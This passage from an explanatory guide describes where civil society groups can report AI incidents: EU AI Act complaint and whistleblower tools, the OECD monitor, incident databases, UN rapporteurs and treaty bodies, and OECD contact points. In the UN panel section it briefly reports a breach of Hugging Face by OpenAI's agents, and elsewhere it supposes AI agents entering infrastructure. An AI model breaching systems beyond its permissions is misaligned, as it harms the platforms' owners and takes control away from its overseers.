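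Outsiders cannot issue an alert, and the regulation does not set up a channel for them to send evidence to the panel. The panel may, however, hold hearings with "stakeholders" to gather evidence for alerts. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may request one from the secretariat. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to confidential material or witnesses who need protection.

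An outsider could also write to individual members, since the Commission must publish their names, CVs and declarations of interest. The regulation neither provides for this nor forbids it. A short, reproducible test showing a model's failure, sent to a member who works on that kind of failure, seems more likely to succeed than a general appeal to all 60. The member would still have to convince 30 colleagues.

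| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Infringements involving systems that the AI Office supervises | No | Reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the remit |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | General-purpose models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Receipt within 7 working days, feedback normally within 3 months |
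| Downstream providers' channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No | Reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel, by majority vote | Risks from general-purpose models | No | Decision by the AI Office within two weeks of a complete alert |

The Commission's descriptions of the three filing tools include no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how many complaints or reports the AI Office has received or whether any led to an investigation.

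### Evidence about a model itself

The Commission tells people not to use the Complaint Tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The channel that covers those articles is open only to downstream providers, and the Whistleblower Tool requires a professional connection. A civil society group with evidence about a general-purpose model, rather than a product built on it, therefore seems to have no formal way to complain.

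A group that learns a developer hid a serious incident from the AI Office cannot report it through the Complaint Tool. This is true even if the model has systemic risk, in which case hiding the incident would breach Article 55 and the AI Office would very much want to know. The group also cannot use the tool to report a freely downloadable model that helps people plan cyberattacks, if the developer offers no product of its own that the group could complain about instead.

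Article 85 arguably covers complaints about models, because it refers to infringements of the Act in general, and Articles 53 to 55 are part of the Act. However, it sends complaints to market surveillance authorities. The AI Office plays that role for the systems it supervises, but its authority over models comes from a different part of the Act, which gives only downstream providers a right to complain. Lawmakers amended much of the Act this summer but left both Article 85 and the downstream providers' provision unchanged. The Commission's reading, that Article 85 does not cover models, is probably the stronger one, though no court appears to have tested it.

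The restriction makes some sense. Several of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 exist to benefit downstream providers, who are well placed to notice when a model's documentation is missing or wrong. Without the restriction, a small office could also receive thousands of complaints about a popular model's outputs. But these reasons are weak for serious incidents, which people outside the industry may well discover first.

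Anyone can still write to the AI Office without having a right to complain. Article 89(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, lets the AI Office take the action it needs to monitor model providers and does not limit where its information comes from. Staff could read an unsolicited report and open an inquiry on their own initiative. The sender would not be entitled to a reference number or a reply, much like someone who writes to an AI safety institute. The Commission's FAQ on handling complaints is worth reading before settling for a letter, because it covers the tool's scope in more detail and may deal with borderline cases.

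If the model's developer sells its own chatbot with the same fault, a group may also be able to complain about the chatbot instead of the model. The group would have to find a rule for AI systems that the chatbot breaks, and the AI Office might get the chatbot fixed without examining the underlying model. Alternatively, a small company whose product has suffered from the fault could file as a downstream provider, or an insider could use the Whistleblower Tool.

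### How one group might choose

Nobody in the Kenyan group with the forty chatbot conversations has worked for the Californian company, so they can't use the Whistleblower Tool. One of their sources might be able to, such as a contractor in Nairobi who rated the chatbot's answers for the company. That person could file anonymously but should take legal advice first, because a contract under Kenyan law would not give them the EU's whistleblower protection.

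The group itself would start with the Complaint Tool, but before filing it would need to find out who made the model. The company's terms of service or technical documentation may name a supplier. The AI Office supervises the chatbot if the company trained the model itself. If the company licensed the model from another firm, a national authority supervises the chatbot, unless it is part of a designated platform.

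The group next needs to show that the company offers the same chatbot in the EU and that it behaves the same way there, since use in Brazil alone does not bring a product under the AI Act. A partner organisation in Lisbon could open test accounts there and repeat the kinds of exchange that went wrong. Portuguese is an official EU language, so the group can submit the Brazilian conversations untranslated.

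The group then has to choose which rule to cite. Article 5's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits best, but it requires evidence that the chatbot distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The group can use the Portuguese tests as evidence of what the chatbot does and statements from the Brazilian families as evidence of what happened to the teenagers. If the chatbot also claimed to be human, the group could allege a breach of Article 50 as well, which would be easier to prove. The group should remove the teenagers' names and other identifying details wherever the case does not depend on them, since the company may later see parts of the file.

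Before submitting, the group must decide whether to let the AI Office refer the complaint to a national authority. If the AI Office supervises the chatbot, it may not need to refer the complaint. If it does not supervise the chatbot, refusing consent would keep the evidence from national officials but would probably end the matter, so the group should normally agree. The main worry is that the complaint will go to a member state without a working market surveillance authority, so the group could ask the AI Office to consider a fundamental rights body as well.

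If the AI Office finds an infringement, it can order the company to change the chatbot, and it must publish the decision with the company's name. Officials in Brazil or Mexico could then read it. Until then, they may hear nothing from the AI Office, because it can use the information it collects in such a case only for the purposes of the AI Act. That limit does not apply to the group's own copies of the conversations, so the group can send them to other bodies the day it files.

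## Getting an incident into the OECD monitor and public databases

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents worldwide, but the Kenyan group can't submit its copies of the conversations to it directly. Software fills the monitor from news reports, so the group has to interest a journalist first. Two non-governmental collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept submissions from anyone. None of the three can investigate a company or order it to change a product.

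### How the monitor selects incidents

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or AIM, gets its material from Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags each event by subject. AIM takes only the events with AI-related tags, such as "generative AI" or "facial recognition". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what has happened to them since November 2024:

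1. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. It works from a summary of each event. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
2. The models then classify the full text of each article in the same way. If the articles don't support the event's label, the most common label among them replaces it. An "incident" with three articles becomes a "hazard" if two of the three describe only a hazard.
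3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new entry.

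The software runs every day on about 1,000 AI events from one to four days earlier. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the software identifies each day, about 10 and about 30, and doesn't explain the difference. By mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,000 entries.

In describing these steps, the OECD mentions no human check before an entry appears. It does not verify the articles, and it asks readers not to present AIM's content as the OECD's official view. An outsider who cites an entry should therefore avoid writing that the OECD "found" anything.

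Civil society groups' work does enter AIM through press coverage. The entries for 12 November 2026 include research by the charity ActionAid on how Instagram recommended misogynistic content to male users in Italy. AIM labelled it an incident. Another entry for that day covers a lawsuit that advocacy groups filed in San Francisco against several AI companies.

A group that wants its evidence to reach AIM the same way can plan its publicity around how the software classifies news stories. Journalists need to know which AI system was involved and what harm has already happened, because a story about possible harm will probably be labelled a hazard rather than an incident. AIM gave the hazard label to reports that candidates in a South Korean exam had cheated with AI smart glasses, because investigators had not confirmed the allegations.

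AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably become a separate event. If newspapers in Nairobi and São Paulo run the chatbot story in the same week, the two reports are more likely to form one entry. The early articles also need to be accurate, because AIM generates its summary when it adds the entry, and a correction a month later may not change the summary.

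### The submission process that has not opened

The OECD has promised a way to get incidents into AIM that would not depend on journalists. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD post about its reporting framework, announced that AIM would gradually include incidents "submitted by stakeholders from diverse backgrounds". That wording seems broad enough to include civil society groups and researchers, but the OECD did not set out eligibility rules there or name who would review submissions.

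As of 2 December 2026, the OECD's submission process had not opened. The OECD described it as "currently being developed", as it had in September 2025. Submissions would follow the common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

The OECD also intends to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to the monitor. If it does, a published decision by the AI Office against the chatbot's maker could appear there even if no newspaper covered it.

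### Submitting to the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database already works more or less as the OECD's promised channel would, except that no government backs it. The engineer Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Submitters fill in a form with the web address, title, author, date and full text of a source document, and the date of the incident if the source supports one.

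The source doesn't have to be a newspaper. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to prefer primary public documents, such as court filings or regulators' notices, then independent reports with clear sourcing, then specialist and local sources. Editors can use a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. The Kenyan group could therefore publish its findings on its own website and submit that page, though editors would consider how independent it was.

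Editors then apply five tests:

- The source describes a specific event, or a series that someone could trace.
- It establishes that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model.
- The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system.
- Someone or something suffered harm, or came credibly close to it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

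The forty conversations could fail the first test if the group presents them only as a pattern. Editors usually file a general study as an "issue", meaning a hazard or concern without a qualifying event. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, editors also look for something beyond the reply itself, such as signs that someone relied on it, repeated harmful exchanges, or psychological injury. The group would do better to describe one teenager's case, with a date, what the chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards, and to submit the wider pattern alongside it.

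Near misses qualify if something outside the system, such as a watchful parent, prevented the harm. They usually don't qualify if a built-in safeguard prevented it, as when a chatbot detects the danger and ends the conversation. A flaw that researchers find in a laboratory test normally counts as an issue rather than an incident.

If a submission passes, an editor checks whether the database already covers the event. The editor adds a second article or a later lawsuit to the existing record. For a new event, the editor writes a cautious title, often with "reportedly" or "allegedly", and a description of about 500 characters. The editors don't decide whether the allegations are true.

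### Submitting to AIAAIC

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes a wider range of material, including disputes in which the harm is unclear. Submitters use its online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, to give a short description and the date the matter happened or escalated. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. It reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide.

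The form requires the submitter's real name and an email address, but AIAAIC promises to handle reports "in strict confidence". Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, filed a test incident with each database and found that both review reports before publication and that AIAAIC does not publish contributors' details. As of May 2024, anonymous submitters had reported 96 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, about 15%.

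| Record | Who can submit | What it needs | Who selects entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly, as of 2 December 2026 | News coverage that Event Registry picks up | Language models |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A source document that the public can read | Editors |
| AIAAIC Repository | Anyone | A description, an email address and a real name | Reviewers, using the user guide |

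### Whether international bodies use the databases

International bodies have borrowed from the databases' structure, but there is much less evidence that they respond to individual entries. The OECD studied the AI Incident Database as one of four models for its reporting framework. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) credits that framework with starting work on incident standards at two standards organisations, ETSI and ISO. He has an obvious interest in the database's influence, although the OECD's account supports the part about its framework. The OECD also lists the other collection in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (*AIAAIC Repository*).

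AIM gets its events from the news, so entries in either database don't automatically appear there, but they can if a journalist picks them up. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-authored, recounts this partly as a warning, because the "study" was an informal post.

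### What the records can show

An entry can show that someone publicly alleged a particular harm, when they alleged it, and what evidence they gave. Counts of entries are much harder to interpret, because they may rise when a product becomes more dangerous, when more people use it, or when journalists become more interested in it.

Abraham and colleagues tested how reliable incident counts are in a field with better data, comparing autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database with companies' mandatory reports to California. The state requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions.

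They then sorted each month into one of six phases, much as health agencies describe the stages of an epidemic. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They classified the database's series and California's series separately and checked how often the two gave the same answer. The phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, or 13 months. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of these figures is probably a slip.)

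Some matches would occur by luck. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7% of months. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two series achieved:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa here was 0.062, so the phase in the database gave almost no information about the phase in California's records. Reporting delays don't explain the gap, because shifting the series by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation.

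Much of the mismatch comes from the 54% of months in which the database had no incidents, while California's records never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. Minor collisions rarely make the news. The comparison may also have been somewhat unfair to the database, because its vehicle incidents included some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The researchers removed both only in a later part of the analysis. A result for vehicles in one state doesn't give an error rate for chatbots or show that any single entry is wrong.

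The entries were more useful when people read them. From the text and their own knowledge of the industry, Abraham and colleagues identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. They didn't use California's collision data. Because they relied partly on what they already knew, the exercise doesn't show that people unfamiliar with the industry would have chosen the same events.

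The OECD's figures have a similar limit, since they measure media attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that each theme's share of coverage follows an increasing, intermittent or declining pattern. A declining share doesn't mean that the harm is declining. For example, if stories about privacy rose from 50 out of 500 to 60 out of 1,000, their share would drop from 10% to 6%.

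The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent trend. The OECD has described an exponential increase in AI incidents, while according to AIM's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. These can both be true, because AI news can grow faster than incidents do.

AIM also counts some items that few people would call incident reports. In November 2026, it listed a new cruise missile and a central banker's warning about jobs as hazards. The Kenyan group could use the monitor to find similar cases in other countries, but it shouldn't cite the total as proof that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

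### What publication achieves

Recording an incident does not oblige anyone to act on it. The AI Incident Database lists investigations, fines and recalls as "responses" to an incident, but taking those steps is up to regulators, courts and companies. The OECD sets out no procedure for investigating an AIM entry or raising it with the company or government concerned. The World Health Organization also scans the news, looking for signs of disease outbreaks, but it can ask the government concerned about what it finds.

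Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, proposes a compulsory federal repository whose reports officials could investigate. This would close part of this gap, though the repository would still be a national body.

Whether a record leads to action depends largely on whether anyone can act on it. After an Uber test vehicle killed a person in 2018, Uber suspended its autonomous operations and regulators in several states investigated. Abraham and colleagues contrast this case with deepfake software, which people had already copied thousands of times, so no company could recall it. The companion chatbot is closer to the Uber case, because one company runs it and can change it.

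Publication still has practical uses. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sees the existing databases mainly as a way to hold developers publicly accountable. The databases also help people connect similar cases from different countries. Editors at the AI Incident Database can link separate events as "variants" if they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A school in Mexico and a parent in India could find the Brazilian case and add their own. This would make the cluster visible, though an official would still have to notice it.

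Companies are unlikely to report their own incidents to these databases. McGregor argues that a firm that documents harm from its own products may be creating evidence for people who want to sue it. He also thinks governments are reluctant to collect data that could increase the liability of powerful companies. The databases will therefore depend on journalists and volunteers for much of their content. In May 2024, four named submitters accounted for about half of the AI Incident Database's incidents, according to Agarwal and Nene.

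### What it costs the reporter

A confidential submission protects the person who submits it but doesn't protect people named in a published report. The AI Incident Database's editors prefer to describe victims by group, such as "elderly scam victims", and take extra care when a source might name a child, but they also preserve the source's full text. If the Kenyan group's report names a teenager, the name may remain in the archive even if the database's own summary omits it. The group therefore has to remove names, schools and other identifying details before it publishes.

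Publication can also expose an insider, such as a contractor who reported anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, if a newspaper prints details that only three people knew. Publication also alerts the company, which may change the chatbot before investigators can test it. That would be good for the teenagers but could weaken the complaint. The group could save dated recordings and file with the AI Office before publishing, but it shouldn't delay for long if the chatbot is still encouraging self-harm.

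Relying on the press works worst in countries where journalists are not free to report. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and they caution that a lack of records does not mean a country has had no incidents. In AIAAIC's collection, Agarwal and Nene counted 424 entries for the United States, 46.9% of the total, and 21 for India, which has about four times as many people. AIM ranks outlets within each country to balance its sources, but this helps only if a local outlet has run the story.

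Suppose a welfare ministry's system wrongly cuts off payments, and no local editor dares to report it. The incident will probably not reach AIM unless a foreign outlet covers it. A local group could instead give its evidence to an organisation abroad, which could publish it under its own name and submit the page to the AI Incident Database. The local group would not be named, but officials who recognised the documents might still work out who supplied them.

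## What United Nations bodies and channels between states accept

A group may be able to submit evidence of an AI incident to the United Nations, depending on which part of the UN it writes to. The two UN bodies that deal specifically with AI have no public procedure for receiving incident reports. UN human rights experts do have one, and they accepted complaints from the public long before chatbots existed. The OECD also has a system for complaints about multinational companies, but it works through national offices. Governments have set up other channels for AI that only governments or the companies can use.

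### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and asked it for "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel produces one summary report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military AI is outside its mandate.

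The Panel reviews "existing research", so forty raw chatbot conversations probably wouldn't qualify, but a published study of them might. The subject would fit, because child safety falls within one of the seven areas covered in the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Kenyan group would need to explain how it chose the conversations and give enough detail for others to repeat its tests. Even then, the study might wait most of a year for the next annual report.

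The resolution's only provision on outside help lets the Panel "consult informally with external experts". It doesn't specify how an expert can offer evidence or whether the Panel has to reply. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, blames political expediency, saying that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the Panel's leaders to work out its rules of procedure. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he is well placed to know, though the bloc had wanted governments to have a larger role in the Panel than they got.

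The lack of rules could help outsiders, because the Panel could probably start accepting evidence from them without going back to the General Assembly. Governments would have no formal right to approve what it concluded from that evidence. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings don't need UN review or approval.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has so far shown little sign of having a channel for outside evidence. Its website has a mailing list for people who want updates, but the site's menu includes no form for submitting evidence. The FAQ's answer on how stakeholders can engage repeats the resolution's wording, with more information promised later. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that outsiders could not tell whose evidence the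 Panel admitted or how it weighed the source of that evidence. They asked the Panel to publish the submissions it receives and summaries of its meetings.

An outsider could still write to individual members, as with the EU's scientific panel, but should choose carefully. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when they applied, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations for individual members. Without clear rules on confidentiality, it would be unwise to send a member anything that could identify a witness.

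The Panel can choose to examine a single incident. It has done so once, in its September 2026 brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Panel used the companies' disclosures, an outside investigation and wider research. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel picked this incident before any other. This matters to anyone with a different incident to report, because the resolution sets no criteria for choosing a brief's subject.

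According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts "from frontier AI labs and AI safety institutes" to engage further. dpa-AFX's account of his invitation does not mention civil society.

The UN describes the Panel as an early-warning system, but nobody outside the Panel can require it to consider a warning, and its findings don't oblige anyone to act. By contrast, the AI Office must at least consider a qualified alert from the EU's panel.

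### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The resolution provides for a plenary open to all these groups, a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions.

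Civil society helped lead the discussion. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Just before the meeting, Finlay (2026) wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that she hoped it would lead governments and others to connect separate scientific reviews, strengthen the institutions that test AI and support open science. She did not propose a way to receive reports of individual incidents.

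A participant could mention the chatbot case in a discussion, but nobody at the Dialogue is responsible for investigating it. The UN says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. Its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs appointed by the President of the General Assembly. A public meeting is also a poor place to describe what happened to a particular teenager.

The Dialogue is more useful to a group that wants a reporting channel to exist. The co-chairs of the second session will consult governments on priorities for international AI governance. Under the resolution, they are to take account of contributions from other stakeholders. That session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The General Assembly may then reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue during a wider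 review of UN digital policy. *UN AI Governance*, a guide by the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, is a good place to check for chances to take part or send written comments.

In September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, and dpa-AFX reports that the declaration pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. Outsiders could ask those governments, some of which may be receptive, to authorize any such body to receive reports from the public.

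### Letters to special rapporteurs

Special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to monitor a subject or a country. Their subjects include privacy, freedom of expression, health, extreme poverty and the sexual exploitation of children. A separate working group deals with business and human rights. None of them needs a mandate on AI to consider an AI incident, because they examine the effect on people's rights, whatever technology caused it.

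Anyone can ask them to take up a case:

1. The submitter fills in an online form at the UN human rights office in Geneva. It asks who suffered harm, what happened, when and where, and who was responsible.
2. The experts decide whether to act. They look for a credible, detailed account and normally want the victim's consent. They can decline a case without explaining why.
3. If they take it up, they write to the government concerned, and sometimes to a company, to set out the allegations and ask questions. They usually ask for an answer within 60 days. When harm is continuing or about to happen, they can send an urgent appeal.
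4. The human rights office later publishes the letter and any reply.

The second step has no fixed timeline, and many letters receive no reply. But the victim does not have to go to court first, and the government does not need to have ratified a particular treaty. The experts keep the submitter's identity confidential, but their letters normally name the victims, so the Kenyan group should ask them to leave out the teenagers' names. It should also send the conversations and the families' statements, because the experts' code of conduct does not let them rely on press reports alone.

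This is probably the best UN route for the local group whose welfare ministry wrongly cut off payments. The ministry can't stop the submission from reaching the experts, and it will hear about the allegations only when they write to it.

In 2019, Philip Alston, then the special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent a legal submission to a court in The Hague about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Dutch civil society groups had brought the case. In February 2020, the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The case is evidence that rapporteurs will take an interest in automated systems, but it is weaker evidence that their letters can stop one, because the order came from a national court.

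Rapporteurs have written to technology companies too, including NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus spyware. They could write to the chatbot's developer and to the governments of Brazil and the United States, but they can't demand the company's logs or order it to change anything. The main benefit may be publication, because a letter from UN experts is public. The group can submit it to the AI Incident Database, and a newspaper that ignored the original evidence might report on the letter.

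### Complaints to treaty bodies

A treaty body is a committee of experts that monitors whether states comply with a UN human rights treaty. Eight of these committees can hear complaints from individuals on matters such as civil and political rights, racial discrimination, disability and the rights of children. The complaint must be against a state, not a company, and that state must have accepted the committee's power to hear complaints.

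Victims can file for themselves. A civil society group can file on their behalf, normally with their written consent, but it can't complain simply because it has found a problem. The committees don't accept anonymous complaints, though they can leave a victim's name out of the published decision. The procedure is slower and more formal than writing to a rapporteur:

1. The victim first tries the remedies available in the country concerned, usually by going to court and appealing.
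2. The victim or a representative sends the complaint to the UN human rights office. The Committee on the Rights of the Child normally sets a deadline of one year after the last domestic decision.
3. If the committee registers the complaint, it can ask the state to prevent irreparable harm while the case continues.
4. The state generally has six months to respond, and the complainant can comment on its response.
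5. The committee decides whether it can hear the case and, if so, whether the state violated the treaty. It may recommend compensation or a change in the law.

The international stage alone often takes several years, and the committees cannot force a state to follow their recommendations.

Victims can skip a domestic remedy that would take unreasonably long or is unlikely to bring effective relief. Expecting to lose is not enough. A family might argue that no Brazilian court could order an urgent change to a foreign chatbot, but it would need evidence.

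Under the rule on domestic remedies, a complaint must go through national institutions first, but they do not control whether it can go further. If a court rejects a family's final appeal, the family can then go to the committee. This process is slow, so it is a poor way to stop harm that is still spreading.

In the chatbot case, the families would have to complain about Brazil. The United States has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child or accepted individual complaints under the UN treaties it has ratified. Brazil has accepted the children's committee's complaints procedure. The families could argue that Brazil failed to protect its children from a company doing business there, and cite the committee's 2021 guidance on the digital environment, which tells states to protect children from harm by businesses.

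A climate case suggests how the committee might respond. In 2019, 16 children, including Greta Thunberg, complained that Brazil and four other countries were doing too little to cut emissions. The committee accepted in 2021 that a state can be responsible for harm that emissions from its territory cause to children in other countries. It still dismissed the case because the children had not tried the national courts first. The reasoning on harm abroad might extend to exported AI products, but it would help only against a state that had accepted the procedure.

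No treaty body appears to have ruled yet on harm from an AI system, so a group with a strong case that can wait several years could set an important precedent by complaining to one. A group that needs a quick answer is better off writing to a rapporteur. Sometimes a group can do both, since a letter to a rapporteur does not usually prevent a later complaint to a treaty body.

### Company complaints under the OECD Guidelines

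The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from more than 50 governments on how companies should behave at home and abroad. The governments want companies to look for harm their business may cause, prevent it and help put it right. In 2023, they revised the guidelines to cover the development, sale and use of technology more clearly, so a complaint about a chatbot would fall under them. The complaint wouldn't have to allege that a company broke any law.

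The complaint goes to a national contact point rather than to the OECD itself. Each participating government has one of these offices, which promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. Individuals, unions and civil society groups can all file, even from countries that do not participate. The Kenyan group could therefore file, because Brazil and the United States participate although Kenya does not. Complaints usually go to the country where the problem occurred, so the group would probably start in Brazil and ask the contact point there to coordinate with the American one.

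The contact point first checks whether the issue is genuine, supported by evidence and relevant to the Guidelines. This check should take about three months. If the contact point accepts the complaint, it offers to mediate between the group and the company. It then publishes a statement on the outcome. The whole process should take roughly a year but often takes longer.

The company can refuse to take part. If it does, some contact points examine the evidence and say whether the company followed the Guidelines, while others, traditionally including the American one, do not make such findings. A group should check the contact point's rules before deciding whether to spend a year on a complaint.

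In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, which sold surveillance software. They alleged that the authorities in Bahrain had used it against activists. Nearly two years later, the contact point said it could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but found that the company's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines. The groups got an official finding about the company's conduct without proving their most serious allegation. What the contact point could establish was limited because it can't compel a company to produce its sales records.

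Many contact points sit in ministries for trade, business or foreign affairs, so they may face the same conflicts of interest that can affect a national regulator. As a partial check, OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups, can ask the OECD's investment committee to consider whether a contact point handled a case properly. The committee can clarify how the Guidelines should work and recommend improvements, but it does not hear the complaint again or make a finding about the company.

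### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya. Members compare ways of testing advanced models and run some tests together.

The network does not appear to have a public procedure for incident reports, so an outsider would have to persuade a member to share the evidence. Because Kenya is a founding member, the Kenyan group could at least approach its own country's officials. Those officials could ask other members to repeat the group's tests, but would have no duty to ask.

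Finlay would like the network's institutes to work more closely with the UN Panel, mainly on what to measure and how. If they do, an institute that reproduced the chatbot's behaviour might be able to present its results to the Panel as research. The outsider's evidence would then reach an international body, but only after a national body had taken it seriously.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

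Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents at their summit in Washington in September 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is mainly meant to stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an example from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and the other country's government needs a quick way to explain that it did not order an attack.

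The two governments have published few details since. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, pointed out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not make clear who would staff the channel, how the countries would respond to an alert, or what would count as an incident.

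Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not cover the incident channel. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called in general terms for more communication about AI safety risks. Neither account shows that the channel has opened. The two leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

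Even a working channel would be of little use to most outsiders. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular talks modelled partly on an existing arrangement between the two countries' armed forces on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Opening the channel to the public would make it harder to keep the scope narrow, and self-harm among teenagers in Brazil would probably fall outside that scope. A researcher who found AI agents inside a power company's network could warn one of the two governments, but that government would decide whether to tell the other.

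### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. Since 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' reports on how they follow the code. These reports describe a company's practices, such as how it tests models and manages risks, rather than particular incidents.

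Outsiders can read the companies' answers but can't file a report themselves. The code encourages developers to make it easier for users and third parties to report problems after a product's release. If the chatbot's developer has taken part, the Kenyan group could compare what the company wrote about handling such reports with what happened when the group contacted it. A clear mismatch would strengthen a complaint to a national contact point, which can look at how a company responds to harm. The mismatch wouldn't oblige the OECD to investigate, because the framework has no complaint procedure.

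### The recipients side by side

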